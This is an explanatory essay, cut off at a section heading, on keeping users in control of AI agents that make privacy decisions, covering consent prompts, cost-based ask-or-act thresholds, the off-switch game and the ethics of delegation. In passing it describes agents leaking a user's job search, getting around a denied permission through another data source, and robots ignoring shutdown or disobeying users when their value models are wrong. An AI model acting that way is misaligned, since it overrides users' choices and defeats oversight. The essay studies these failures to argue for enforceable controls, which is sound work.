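# Keeping people in control of AI agents that make privacy decisions for them

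## What it means to let an agent make privacy decisions

A privacy agent is software that makes or recommends decisions about a person's data on that person's behalf. Some privacy agents do only this, such as those that answer cookie banners or manage the permissions on a phone. Others are general assistants built on language models that read mail, fill in forms and book tables, and have to make privacy decisions to complete those tasks. Each decision allows or refuses one flow of personal data, and the person may never learn about it.

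*PrivacyLens* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2024), a collection of scenarios for testing language models, includes a case in which a man called John asks his assistant to help with an email to his manager. The assistant searches his calendar for material, finds a lunch with a recruiter, and mentions in the email that John is "talking to a few companies about switching jobs". The assistant disclosed this without anyone attacking the system. It had access to the calendar, and John had asked for the email but never specified which things in his calendar his manager could know about.

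Whether John catches the mistake depends on which parts of the work the assistant does. Zhang, Guo and Li (2024), in *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI*, retell the case and split such a job into retrieving the data, drafting the text and sending it. If the assistant retrieves and drafts but John presses "send", he can at least read the text first. If it also sends the email, he may learn of the disclosure from his manager. If it only retrieves the data and John writes the email himself, he decides what to disclose.

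### The decisions and why people hand them over

*Automating privacy decisions* (Morel and Fischer-Hübner, 2023) distinguishes four types of privacy decision. A permission gives an app access to some of a device's data. A preference setting states what the user wants, but the other party does not have to honour it. Consent allows an organisation to process personal data, and rejection covers refusing or withdrawing consent, objecting and opting out. Both consent and rejection have direct legal effect.

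An assistant like John's also makes privacy decisions that no dialog box prompts. It chooses what to put in a message or a form field, and it discloses information through how it navigates the web. In an example from *Privacy risks of agentic oversharing on the Web*, published by the browser company Brave, an agent shops for glucose tests on Amazon for a user whose files also mention a divorce. The agent could reveal the divorce by typing it into the search box, or through a pattern of clicks from which the site can infer it. An agent also makes a privacy decision when it chooses what to read. *PrivacySkills* (2026) describes an agent that must book a ride after a flight and has only the flight number. To find the terminal, it can ask the user, check a public flight-tracking page or open the user's private travel account. Opening the private account adds more personal information to the agent's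 working material, where a later step can use it, as happened with the calendar.

People let agents make privacy decisions partly because they cannot make them all themselves. Schaub, Balebako and colleagues observe in *A Design Space for Effective Privacy Notices* that privacy policies are often neither usable nor useful, so people ignore them. People are still asked to make privacy decisions, usually while they are trying to do something else.

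People also pay less attention to prompts they see often, an effect called habituation. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023) treats it as one of the main problems that better warnings would have to solve. Cookie banners are a familiar example. According to *(Un)informed Consent* (2019), most of them offer too few options or too many, and they encourage the habit of clicking whatever makes the notice disappear. *Ban Cookie Banners*, a law article that calls for abolishing them, argues that users learn to give up their rights by reflex.

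A rising approval rate does not prove habituation, though. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), which is about people who review code from AI agents, sets out other explanations. Reviewers may approve more because the agent has earned their trust, in which case they should still inspect its work as closely as before. Reviewers with a backlog may take longer over each item and still approve it, whereas habituated reviewers inspect less. Another possible explanation is privacy fatigue, which *Okay whatever* (Habib, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes as a tendency to disclose more over time when the controls are complicated and hard to use.

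These distinctions matter when an agent learns from a person's past answers. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that people may repeatedly approve permission prompts in AI assistants because of fatigue and delivery pressure rather than preference. An agent trained on such approvals would keep accepting requests in the person's name, even ones the person didn't want to accept.

### What makes a flow appropriate

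Most recent work on privacy agents borrows its idea of a good decision from contextual integrity, the theory that a flow of data is appropriate when it fits the norms of its context. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes every flow by five parameters. A restaurant supplies an easy example, which Flemings, Fawaz and colleagues (2025), in *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment*, use: an agent is booking a table and the restaurant asks for the user's phone number. The parameters are then:

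- the data type: a phone number
- the subject, whom the data is about: the user
- the sender: the agent, acting for the user
- the recipient: the restaurant
- the transmission principle, meaning the condition on which the data flows: to complete the reservation

Changing one of these parameters may change the norm too. Sending the same number to an advertising firm is a different flow, and so is sending it to the same restaurant for marketing. Shao and colleagues point out that the news of John's job search would have been acceptable to pass on if it had come from the transcript of a meeting that the manager had attended. If any parameter is missing, there is no definite answer to whether the flow is appropriate.

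Nissenbaum does not equate privacy with secrecy, so an agent does not protect privacy just by refusing the restaurant's request, and the refusal may lose the user the table. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position*, complain that research on language models often adopts the theory's vocabulary but ignores this part of it. Researchers then count leaks of "sensitive" data, or check compliance with a statute, and call the result contextual integrity.

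The theory of contextual integrity fits a little awkwardly with a concern for personal control. Consent is only one of its many transmission principles (others are "in confidence" and "required by law"), and Nissenbaum objects to judging privacy solely by whether the subject has control. Some flows are acceptable even though nobody asked the subject. Others break a norm but prove justified after considering the interests of the people affected, ethical and political values, and the purposes of the context. *Privacy in Context / Interactive Glossary*, by Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider, adds the lacuna, a case where no existing norm covers the flow. Software that reads a person's calendar to write to their manager probably produces a fair number of lacunae.

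The restaurant example shows two gaps in the theory. The five parameters cover the phone number's flow to the restaurant but not what the restaurant later does with it, and Nissenbaum writes that she is increasingly persuaded the theory needs a parameter for use as well. Norms also describe what people in a setting may expect of one another, which leaves open what a particular user wants. Flemings and colleagues note that sharing a number to book a table is generally acceptable, yet a user who has guarded such details in the past might well refuse.

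### From notifying to acting alone

Engineers have long graded machines by how much they do without a human. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank created for remote-controlled undersea work. *Decide Yourself or Delegate* (Marky, Stöver and colleagues, 2024) uses a shorter scale for privacy assistants, taken from Colnago and colleagues, in which the assistant notifies, recommends or decides. Agents that carry out tasks need another level between recommending and deciding alone, in which the agent acts only after the user confirms.

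At the lowest level of autonomy, the agent tells the user that the restaurant wants a phone number and leaves the rest to her. At the next level, it recommends an answer, perhaps with a reason. An agent that acts with confirmation fills in the form and waits for her to approve it. An agent that acts alone gives or withholds the number, and she learns what it did from a log, if at all.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels of increasing autonomy by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The agent contacts an approver only when it meets an obstacle or a consequential action. An observer can only watch the activity log and use an emergency off-switch. The paper's main argument is that a developer chooses the level regardless of the agent's ability, so even a very capable agent can be required to ask before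 every step.

The approver relies on the agent to recognise which actions are consequential, which Feng and colleagues list as an open problem. For example, John's email was a reply to his manager, which looks like routine correspondence, so an agent told to "ask before anything important" could easily have sent it without asking.

An agent can also have different levels of autonomy for different decisions. *The Privacy Guardian Agent* (Freiberger, 2026) proposes software that handles routine cookie choices alone and escalates unclear or high-risk ones, meaning it hands them back to the user. The agent would also escalate when it cannot reliably tell from a site's policy what the site will do with the data.

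### Control before, during and after

Freiberger's proposal involves the user through a profile before any request arrives, a question when a hard case comes up, and a record they can review afterwards.

Users can exercise control beforehand through a profile or a standing permission, which is an instruction that settles future requests of a certain kind. The agent might accept analytics cookies on news sites without a prompt for a user whose profile describes her as "unconcerned", and reject third-party tracking for a "fundamentalist". This spares the user many prompts, but she decides without knowing the situations her decision will govern. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a review of agent permission systems for the point that a permission set in advance may not fit a later context. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security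 as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), "always allow" reduces fatigue but silently widens what the user has agreed to trust. A standing permission to read the calendar is sensible for arranging meetings, but it becomes a problem when the agent writes to the user's boss and could reveal private appointments.

A consent point is a moment at which the agent must get the person's decision before it goes on. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that the prompt summarize the action plainly, indicate how easily the user could undo it, explain the reasons for it, and let the user modify the action as well as approve or reject it. If the user does not respond, the agent should pause. Zhang and colleagues describe how Operator, OpenAI's agent for using a computer, combined such confirmations with a "watch mode" for following its work live. A consent point would have helped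 John, provided he read the draft. But habituation is a problem here too, since a user whose agent asks too often will start approving without reading.

A refusal may also fail to keep information private. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents are designed to look for another path when a user denies a permission. That is helpful if the other path avoids private data. But if John closes his calendar to the assistant to keep his job search quiet, and the recruiter's invitation is also in his inbox, the assistant can still learn about the search from his email.

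After the agent has made a decision, the person can check the log, read the rationale and reverse the decision with an override. The rationale is the reasons the agent gives for its decision, which may not be what produced it. The assistant that Marky and colleagues envisage would let users open its logs at any time, change its settings and overwrite parts of their profile, so that they can at least use a mistake to improve the next decision.

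None of these can replace the others, because the person cannot undo every decision. If the agent withholds a phone number the user would have given, a wrongful refusal, she can see this in the log and send the number herself. If a location permission is too generous, she can switch it off and stop the flow from then on. But wrongful sharing, where the agent discloses what she would have withheld, cannot be fully undone. John can correct his assistant's settings the same afternoon, but his manager will still know. In *From Fragmentation to Integration*, Xu and Li (2026) sketch an agent that reviews a user's old posts when his preferences change and adjusts what he has already shared, but only "to the extent possible". It might take down a photograph, but it cannot change the fact that people have seen it.

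A user can override an agent's decision afterwards to reverse a refusal or change future data flows, but preventing wrongful sharing requires control before the data is sent. Colnago and colleagues, whose idea Morel and Fischer-Hübner discuss, propose that the assistant hold the data in escrow for a time so that the user can object before the recipient gets it.

An agent can also do harm by wrongly refusing to share information. If the agent refuses, the restaurant may give the table to someone else. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu mention a patient who shares health information with the emergency services. If an agent blocked this, a later override might not repair the harm.

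### From privacy assistants to language-model agents

The early tools were rule-based. The Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), a 2002 web standard, let software compare a user's stated wishes with a site's policy, and a tool called Privacy Bird showed the result as a coloured bird in the browser's title bar. P3P needed websites to publish their policies in machine-readable form, which is one reason it never succeeded in practice. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University studied what people wanted to share and with whom. The Usable Privacy Policy Project's *SOUPS Tutorial Session III* dates their work on location sharing to 2006–2012, on app permissions from 2011 and on connected household and public devices from 2014. Researchers used machine learning to predict these preferences, by grouping similar users into profiles or by training models on features such as the app and the type of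 permission, and used the predictions to build assistants for phone permissions.

Both approaches were hard to transfer, because rules written for one domain needed substantial rework in another and the learned models needed data from many users. Newer designs use language models because they can generalise from a handful of examples and read requests in ordinary prose. Some combine them with the older methods. ARIEL, built by Flemings and colleagues, uses rules to check whether a user's earlier choice settles a new request. The larger change may be in the software's purpose. People installed Privacy Bird to look after their privacy, whereas John's assistant was there to write email and had to make the privacy decision as part of that task.

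### Judging well and respecting a choice

According to Freiberger, deciding by hand is impractical for most people, but full automation takes away the agency that meaningful consent requires. A more accurate agent would not resolve this dilemma. If John's manager had taken the news well and offered him a better post, and John, looking back, would have agreed to tell her, the assistant would have predicted his choice correctly. But John would still not have made that choice himself. He also would not have decided when to tell her or how to word it, which is a large part of the choice.

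The same John may click "accept" on dozens of cookie banners a week without reading one. An agent that refused most of them might serve what he cares about better than his own clicks do, because he clicks by reflex. But if he had read a banner and meant his "accept", the agent's refusal would override a real decision, even if the agent had good reasons.

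## When an agent should decide and when it should ask

When someone requests a person's data, the agent can share it, refuse, or ask the person. Decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, compares these options by expected loss, which is how bad a mistake would be multiplied by how likely it is. This makes the rule "ask when unsure" precise by accounting for the severity of a mistake as well as the agent's uncertainty.

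### The basic rule

Let p be the probability that the person would approve the request. Wrongful sharing costs L, wrongful refusal costs M, and the interruption of being asked costs q, all in the same unit. Suppose for now that the person always answers as they would on reflection. The expected costs are then:

- sharing: (1 − p)L, since it is a mistake only if the person would have refused
- refusing: pM
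- asking: q, whatever the answer

Sharing has a lower expected loss than asking when (1 − p)L is less than q, that is, when p exceeds 1 − q/L. Refusing has a lower expected loss than asking when p is below q/M. The agent should ask when p is between these two thresholds.

For the restaurant that wants a phone number, with L = 10, M = 2 and q = 0.5, the agent should share the number if the probability that the user would approve is above 0.95, refuse if it is below 0.25, and ask in between. A single confidence threshold would not work here, because wrongly refusing does much less harm than wrongly sharing. An agent that is 85% sure the user would approve should ask her, but one that is 85% sure she would object should refuse.

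An agent that could not ask would share above a threshold of L/(L + M), here 0.833, and refuse below it. Its expected loss is highest at that threshold, about 1.67, so if asking a question causes a greater loss than that, the agent should never ask.

Chow developed a rule of this kind for pattern-recognition systems in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). The system may decline to label a case, for a penalty of c. As *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule, the system should decline whenever its most likely label has a probability of at most 1 − c. The restaurant rule reduces to Chow's if both kinds of mistake carry a penalty of 1.

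*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied similar reasoning to office software. LookOut, a Microsoft Research prototype, read each email that a user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. Below one threshold it did nothing, above a second it opened the calendar and drafted an appointment, and between them it asked. The thresholds varied with the situation. LookOut required a higher probability before acting when the user was absorbed in other work, because an unwanted calendar window would be more disruptive, and a lower one when the user was in a hurry, because going without help would be worse. Users could also set the two thresholds directly or specify how good or bad each outcome would be. A privacy agent could offer the same control. A user who dreads leaks would raise L, and the agent would share less on its own.

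Horvitz's model treats one decision at a time. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) extends it to tasks with many steps, where an early error spoils the later work. Its model schedules confirmations to minimise the total expected time, including the time to find a mistake, correct it and redo the steps after it. Of 48 participants, 81% preferred these intermediate checks to a single check at the end, and tasks took 13.54% less time with them. But redoing the steps cannot undo a disclosure, because John's manager will already have read the email. A privacy agent has to ask for consent before it shares the data, even if a later check would be quicker.

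An agent may also be able to look for the answer instead of asking. For a single task, *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) proves that no strategy beats searching until a set number of searches have failed and then asking. That number rises with the cost of submitting a question. In one example, the agent asks at once if the cost is 1.5 or less, after three failures if it is 8, and after six if it is 60. Searching has another drawback for a privacy agent, because reading a user's old messages to guess whether she would mind is itself a use of her data.

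*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has language models do the calculation. The model simulates the possible answers to a question, estimates how much they would improve its final choice, and asks only if the improvement outweighs the burden of asking. In the restaurant example, the improvement is the smaller of (1 − p)L and pM, which gives the same two thresholds. On guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. But the experimenters chose a value for the burden of each question, and each task came with a score for right answers, while a privacy agent is given neither number.

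### When the person approves without reading

The basic rule assumes that people's answers match what they would decide on reflection. Suppose that people, when asked, wrongly approve a fraction a of the requests they would refuse on reflection. The expected loss from asking is then q + (1 − p)aL, where p is now the probability that the person would approve on reflection. The agent should share when p is above 1 − q/((1 − a)L) and refuse when p is below (q + aL)/(M + aL). With a = 0.4 and the other values unchanged, the range of p in which the agent should ask shrinks from 0.25–0.95 to 0.75–0.917.

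| p | Share | Refuse | Ask a careful person | Ask a person with a = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 8.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 3.9 |
| 0.50 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.85 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| 0.93 | 0.7 | 1.86 | 0.5 | 0.78 |
| 0.97 | 0.3 | 1.94 | 0.5 | 0.62 |

The largest change is in the middle of the range. At p = 0.5 the agent should ask a careful person, but with a careless one the loss from asking is two and a half times the loss from refusing. The agent should therefore refuse by default whenever p is below 0.75. At the top of the range it should share a little more readily than before, because questions that catch fewer mistakes are less worth the interruption.

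With these costs, the range for asking disappears when a reaches 0.7. If nobody reads the prompts, a is 1, and asking has the same cost as sharing without asking, plus the annoyance of the prompt. The prompt then gives the person no protection, though it does leave a record that they agreed.

Careless answers also mislead an agent that learns p from them. With a = 0.4, the person clicks "allow" on 40% of even the requests they would certainly refuse on reflection. An agent that treated those clicks as considered answers would never estimate p below 0.4, so under the basic rule, with its threshold of 0.25, it would never refuse a request by itself. It would ask about requests it should refuse, and the person would approve 40% of the unwanted ones.

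Some evidence suggests that a is not small in practice. In a screening for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 users of AI agents said that they read consent prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss them. The screening was tiny and did not measure a directly, since some of those users may have wanted to approve most of the requests anyway. Later sections report experiments on whether people notice leaks.

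The prompt's wording matters too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes prompts that show a command but not its effects. Even an attentive person can't answer such a prompt well. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

Because of habituation, q should include the damage to later answers as well as the time lost. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulates sessions of ten tasks in which every prompt raises the chance that the user approves the next one. Fewer prompts helped only if the remaining prompts were the ones that mattered. The simulation assumes this fatigue rather than measuring it, but its result agrees with the formula, which implies that an agent should save its questions for requests where L is high and p is neither very low nor very high. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests stronger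 warnings or a second confirmation for actions that are hard to recover from.

### The off-switch game

Another line of work on deferring to people began with the question of whether a robot would let a person switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot whose goal is to do what is best for a human, but which doesn't know exactly what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow or stop it. Switching off is worth zero. The human knows how much the action is worth to her, but the robot has only a probability distribution over that value.

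A rational human allows the action if its value is positive and stops it if the value is negative. A robot that waits for the human's decision therefore gets the benefit of a good action and avoids the harm of a bad one. Waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, stress that the game covers any situation in which an agent can hand a decision to a human, including whether to share the phone number. Compared with refusing, sharing is worth 2 if the user would approve and −10 if she would not. If the agent is 99% sure she would approve, sharing at once is worth 1.88 on average and waiting for her answer is worth 1.98, so the agent should still ask.

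If q is zero, the basic rule gives the same result, because the range for asking is then 0 to 1. But with q = 0.5, an advantage of 0.1 is too small to justify the interruption. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) notes that Freedman and Gleave showed that the game's main results require free human feedback. A proof that a rational agent will defer is therefore a weak guarantee for an assistant that must treat every question as a burden.

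The result also weakens if the human errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analyse a human who makes mistakes mostly when little is at stake, and a robot whose belief about the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting is then

σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · Pr(C)

Here π′ is how quickly the human's chance of allowing the action rises with its value, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. Waiting for her answer is worthwhile if the robot is very uncertain and her answers reflect what the action is worth to her, but not if the robot is confident and her answers are close to random. In the paper's example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. A user who approves everything by reflex is in much the same position as the toddler, although she could do better if she read the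 prompts.

A designer could make the robot defer more by making it less certain, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that an underconfident robot achieves little. An overconfident robot is hard to correct, so the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence.

Deference can fail even with a perfectly rational human if she and the agent know different things. In an example from Garber and colleagues, a user wants to delete some files. She knows which version of the operating system she has, and the assistant knows which version the deletion code suits. If the assistant always asks, the best she can do is approve on the newer system and refuse on the older one, for an average payoff of 1. If the assistant runs code for the older system without asking and asks only about code for the newer one, the average rises to 1.75.

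Knowledge is often split this way in privacy decisions. John's assistant knew that the draft mentioned the recruiter, and John knew that his manager must not find out. Garber and colleagues prove that if one side can tell the other everything it has observed, the side that receives this information can safely make the decision. John could have decided if he had seen the full sentence and the name of its recipient, but he would have learned almost nothing from a prompt like "Allow calendar access?"

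### When a wrong model of the person leads to disobedience

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) considers a robot that repeatedly receives orders from a person who knows her own preferences but sometimes gives an order that doesn't fit them. The robot infers her preferences from the orders so far and may do something other than what she ordered. Milli and colleagues prove that the best such robot does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, and does better unless the person is perfectly rational. It can do better only by sometimes disobeying. As it learns, it comes to follow only the orders that are best for her.

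This is an argument for letting a privacy agent ignore a careless "allow". But the proof assumes that the robot's model includes everything the person might care about. In simulations, robots whose models left out some of these things disobeyed more than they should have, and could do worse than a robot that simply obeyed. Robots whose models included extra, irrelevant features obeyed more and still did better than one that simply obeyed.

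Suppose an agent models a user's choices by data type and kind of recipient. She usually gives restaurants her phone number, but refuses one because a former partner works there. The model can't represent that reason, so her refusal looks like a mistake to the agent. If the agent "corrects" it, the restaurant gets the number she wanted to withhold.

Milli and colleagues propose a test for such gaps. The robot obeys for an initial period (ten orders in their simulation) and checks how many of those orders its own method of inference would have led it to carry out. Unless it would have carried out nearly all of them, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now designers should make them err on the side of obedience.

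Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how badly things can go when a robot's model of human values is wrong. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game. In Carey's example, a robot has a 10% chance of a sign error in its model of the human's values. In half of those cases the error leads to a loss of 50, while the human can gain at most 2 from the game. Letting the human give a shutdown instruction does not help, because the faulty robot calculates that ignoring it is better for her. The game has a negative expected value whatever she does. Hard-coding the robot to obey the instruction raises the expected value to 0.9, but this protection fails if the robot can avoid the situations in which the instruction works.

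This is a good reason to enforce a user's refusal independently of the agent's estimate of what she wants. If John denies the assistant access to his calendar, the operating system should block it no matter how confident the assistant is that he wouldn't mind. Even then, the assistant could get around the block through the recruiter's invitation in his inbox, as in Carey's last case.

### Putting a price on the choice itself

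In all these models, the person's answer matters only as information about what is good for them. An agent that could predict the answer perfectly would have no reason to ask, so the models don't account for John's interest in deciding for himself what to tell his manager.

One way to account for the value of making the choice oneself, v, is to subtract it from the cost of asking, which becomes q − v. In the restaurant example, v = 0.3 moves the thresholds out to 0.98 and 0.1. If v exceeds q, the cost of asking is negative. The costs of sharing and refusing are never negative, so the agent should always ask, even if p is 0.999.

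That holds for a person who answers carefully. With a = 0.4, v would have to exceed q + aL, or 4.5, before the agent should ask about requests the person would almost certainly refuse. And v should be lower for someone who clicks "allow" without reading, because doing so is hardly an exercise of choice.

The value of v can't be the same for every decision either. If it were high enough to guarantee John a say in his job search, he would also have to answer every cookie banner. A sensible v would be close to zero for analytics cookies and high for news that could get him fired.

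The more serious objection is that the agent should not weigh John's claim to make the decision against the burden of interrupting him. If he is in an important meeting, q may rise above v, and the agent may then decide for him, but being busy does not weaken his claim. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats authorization as a hard constraint, which no expected benefit can outweigh. Its agent keeps a ledger of what the user has authorized, for which purposes and until when, and only a verified act of consent or revocation can change it. An estimate that John would probably agree does not count as permission, although the agent may still ask him for it. The agent weighs interruptions and losses of privacy only when choosing among actions it has permission to take.

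Research on shutdown has led to a similar structure. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that, in the class of environments it studies, no single reward function can meet all five standard criteria for an agent that accepts correction. It ranks separate objectives instead, so that the task counts only after the safety objectives. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) likewise gives the instruction to shut down lexical priority, so no gain on the task can compensate for disobeying it. An assistant built this way would obey "don't tell my manager" however much disobeying it would improve the email.

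Benavoli and colleagues give another reason to doubt that a single scale can rank every option. Some options are incomparable. John, for example, may find telling his manager neither better nor worse than keeping quiet. If he has to choose anyway, he may choose differently on different days, and Benavoli and colleagues prove that the agent will then model him as irrational. In the off-switch game, a confident agent defers less to a human it models as irrational. The agent would therefore be most likely to decide for John in the cases that only he could settle.

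If strict priority covered every flow of data, the agent would ask about everything, just as it does when v exceeds q. The most workable arrangement is probably the one in Tang and colleagues' framework, where the agent uses cost-based thresholds within what the person has authorised and must ask about anything outside it. The wording of the authorisation then determines which rule applies. For example, a broad reading of "Use my calendar to help with email" would have permitted the sentence about the recruiter.

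### What the theory cannot supply

The losses in these examples are invented, and the thresholds are sensitive to them. If L is 50 instead of 10, the agent may share only above 0.99, and if L is 2, it may share above 0.75. Only the ratios between the losses matter, which makes the task a little easier, but even those are hard to know in advance. The harm to John from the disclosure, for example, depended on how his manager took the news.

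The agent's p also needs to be calibrated, so that the person would approve about 95% of the requests to which it assigns a probability of 0.95. Suppose the agent reports 0.96 for a group of requests, but the person would approve only 85% of them. It will share the data every time, with an average loss of 1.5 per request, three times the loss from asking.

*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) notes that Chow's rule is optimal if the true probabilities are known. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule is not optimal when the estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of answer. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) also advises against applying the rule to inexact scores estimated from data, which are the only kind a privacy agent has. The prompts in *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) tell a language model its chance of answering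 correctly with and without looking something up, and let it weigh accuracy against delay. Someone still has to produce those numbers, and later sections report how well agents' confidence matches people's actual choices.

Calibration is hardest to check near the sharing threshold, where it matters most. An agent that shares at a true p of 0.90 instead of 0.95 makes twice as many wrongful disclosures. But forty past answers from one user would include about four refusals at 0.90 and two at 0.95, a difference that chance could easily produce. Data from other users would help only if those users resemble her.

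The agent's own decisions also limit what it can learn. Tang and colleagues point out that a system sees people's reactions only when it intervenes. If a privacy agent refuses a request without asking the user, it doesn't find out whether she would have said yes, unless she reads the log and objects. An agent whose estimate of p is too low may therefore keep refusing without asking, and never correct the estimate.

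## Ethical arguments about choosing on someone's behalf

An agent that acts only within what a person has authorised still has many decisions to make, and it needs a standard for making them. "Do what she wants" is ambiguous. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes several things an AI system could be aligned with, including a person's instructions, intentions, preferences and interests. A privacy agent could base its decisions on the choice the person would make now, her stated preference, the choice she would make if informed, or her interests.

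### One user, four answers

Suppose a user, Ruth, told her agent at set-up that she values privacy and asked it not to share her location. Since then she has tapped "allow" on every request that reached her. Now a weather app requests her precise location at all times. Ruth doesn't know that the company behind it sells location histories. The app can show rain along her cycling route if it has her precise location while it is open. Ruth lives beside a river, and the app can also send flood warnings, which need only her approximate location, but need it at all times.

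If the agent asked her now, she would tap "always allow". She had said she preferred to share nothing. If she knew about the sales, she would share her precise location only while the app is open, because she wants the rain map but would rather go without the warnings than be tracked in the background. A worried relative might say that getting the warnings is in her interests.

| The agent is faithful to | What it gives the app | What it should make of an override |
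|---|---|---|
| the choice she would make now | precise location, always | its prediction was wrong, so it obeys and updates |
| her stated preference | nothing | an exception or a change of mind, so it obeys and asks which |
| her informed choice | precise location while the app is open | she may lack a relevant fact, so it tells her and then obeys |
| her interests | approximate location, always | evidence about what is good for her, which other evidence could outweigh |

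None of the four is safe to follow blindly. Ruth's taps are what *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* would call preferences. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) warns that such preferences may be misinformed, harmful or adaptive, meaning that people have adjusted them to what they think they can get. For example, Ruth may allow everything because apps stopped working when she refused. Her statement at set-up is weak because she made it before she had heard of the rain map. Nobody can observe her informed choice, and it depends on which facts the agent thinks she should have.

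*A Value-Centered Exploration of Data Privacy and Personalized Privacy Assistants* (Carter, 2022) gives two explanations for the "privacy paradox", in which people like Ruth say they are concerned about privacy but don't act accordingly. The first is that their behaviour shows how much they really value privacy compared with the service on offer. The second is that it reflects bias and mental shortcuts. Carter finds that psychology overwhelmingly supports the second, which makes Ruth's taps poor evidence of what she values, though they aren't necessarily all mistakes.

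An agent can at least ask users what they want when they are about to accept something that conflicts with their stated preferences. Morel and Fischer-Hübner describe a design by Angulo and colleagues in which a dialog asks whether the user accepts the mismatch for this transaction only or for future ones too. If the user accepts it for future ones, the software updates their preferences.

The last row of the table is the troubling one, because an agent that serves Ruth's interests has no principled reason to obey her. But the standard an agent uses to guess before Ruth has spoken doesn't have to apply after she has. The agent can guess what she would choose if she were informed, tell her about the sales, and still treat her override as final.

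### The case for delegation

Almost nobody reads each privacy request and thinks about it, though an agent that answers for Ruth would look bad next to someone who did. Carter cites one estimate that as few as 0.24% of people read online privacy policies, and another that reading every policy a person encounters in a year would take 244 hours. The design of the notices also influences people's choices. Pre-selecting "Agree to All" raises consent, and a long legal document may reassure people because it looks like their idea of a strict policy. In *Murky Consent*, Solove (2024) borrows the legal scholar Heidi Hurd's phrase that consent works "moral magic", turning wrongful acts into legitimate ones, and describes "fictions of consent" in privacy law. If Ruth's tap is such a fiction, she loses little when an agent answers for her.

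Shorter notices might not help much. In *Agentizing Privacy Preferences Without Privatizing Data Protection Policy*, Pasquale and Carter (a different Carter) (2025) imagine that courts stop enforcing long online terms, so companies have to make their requests in a few plain paragraphs. They expect that most people still wouldn't read them and would pass the job to AI. They therefore propose consumer agents whose main task is to reject objectionable terms automatically. A short interview would give the agent its user's broad preferences, much as the "Five Wishes" form helps patients state in advance what care they want at the end of life.

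The other argument for delegation, made by Freiberger, is that if an agent makes the routine decisions, users avoid habituation and keep their attention for uncertain or high-stakes ones. This matters most for the users Carter calls apathetic, who would prefer more protection but feel so overwhelmed that they accept everything and "no longer care".

Carter explains what has gone wrong for such users with a theory of autonomy by the philosopher Suzy Killmister, which has four dimensions:

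- self-definition: a person's goals, beliefs and values are consistent with one another
- self-realisation: she intends what her deliberation recommends, and does what she intends
- self-unification: her actions fit her values
- self-constitution: she forms commitments and intentions in the first place

In Carter's example, a woman who values her health considers whether a running app should see her health data, decides that it should, and allows it. She does well on every count, even though she gives her data away. Ruth may be failing in one of several ways. If she means to refuse but taps "allow" out of haste, she fails at self-realisation, and a well-timed pause might be enough to help her. If she has stopped forming intentions about her data at all, she fails at self-constitution, and another prompt would probably make that worse. If she values both privacy and efficiency, whatever she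 does goes against one of those values, and an agent could ease the conflict by making refusal quick.

Carter's own design, a "value-centered privacy assistant", leaves the decision to the user. It warns users when an app they are about to download has data practices that conflict with their values, and suggests similar apps that fit those values better. *In Pursuit of Privacy* (2023) tested a prototype and found that it helped participants download more apps consistent with their values. The paper presents this result as a proof of concept. Carter also objects to designs that push people towards privacy, because such designs can lead people to act in ways they would not endorse. By that reasoning, an agent that refused everything for Ruth's own good would be as disrespectful to her as a manipulative cookie banner.

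### Consent as an act

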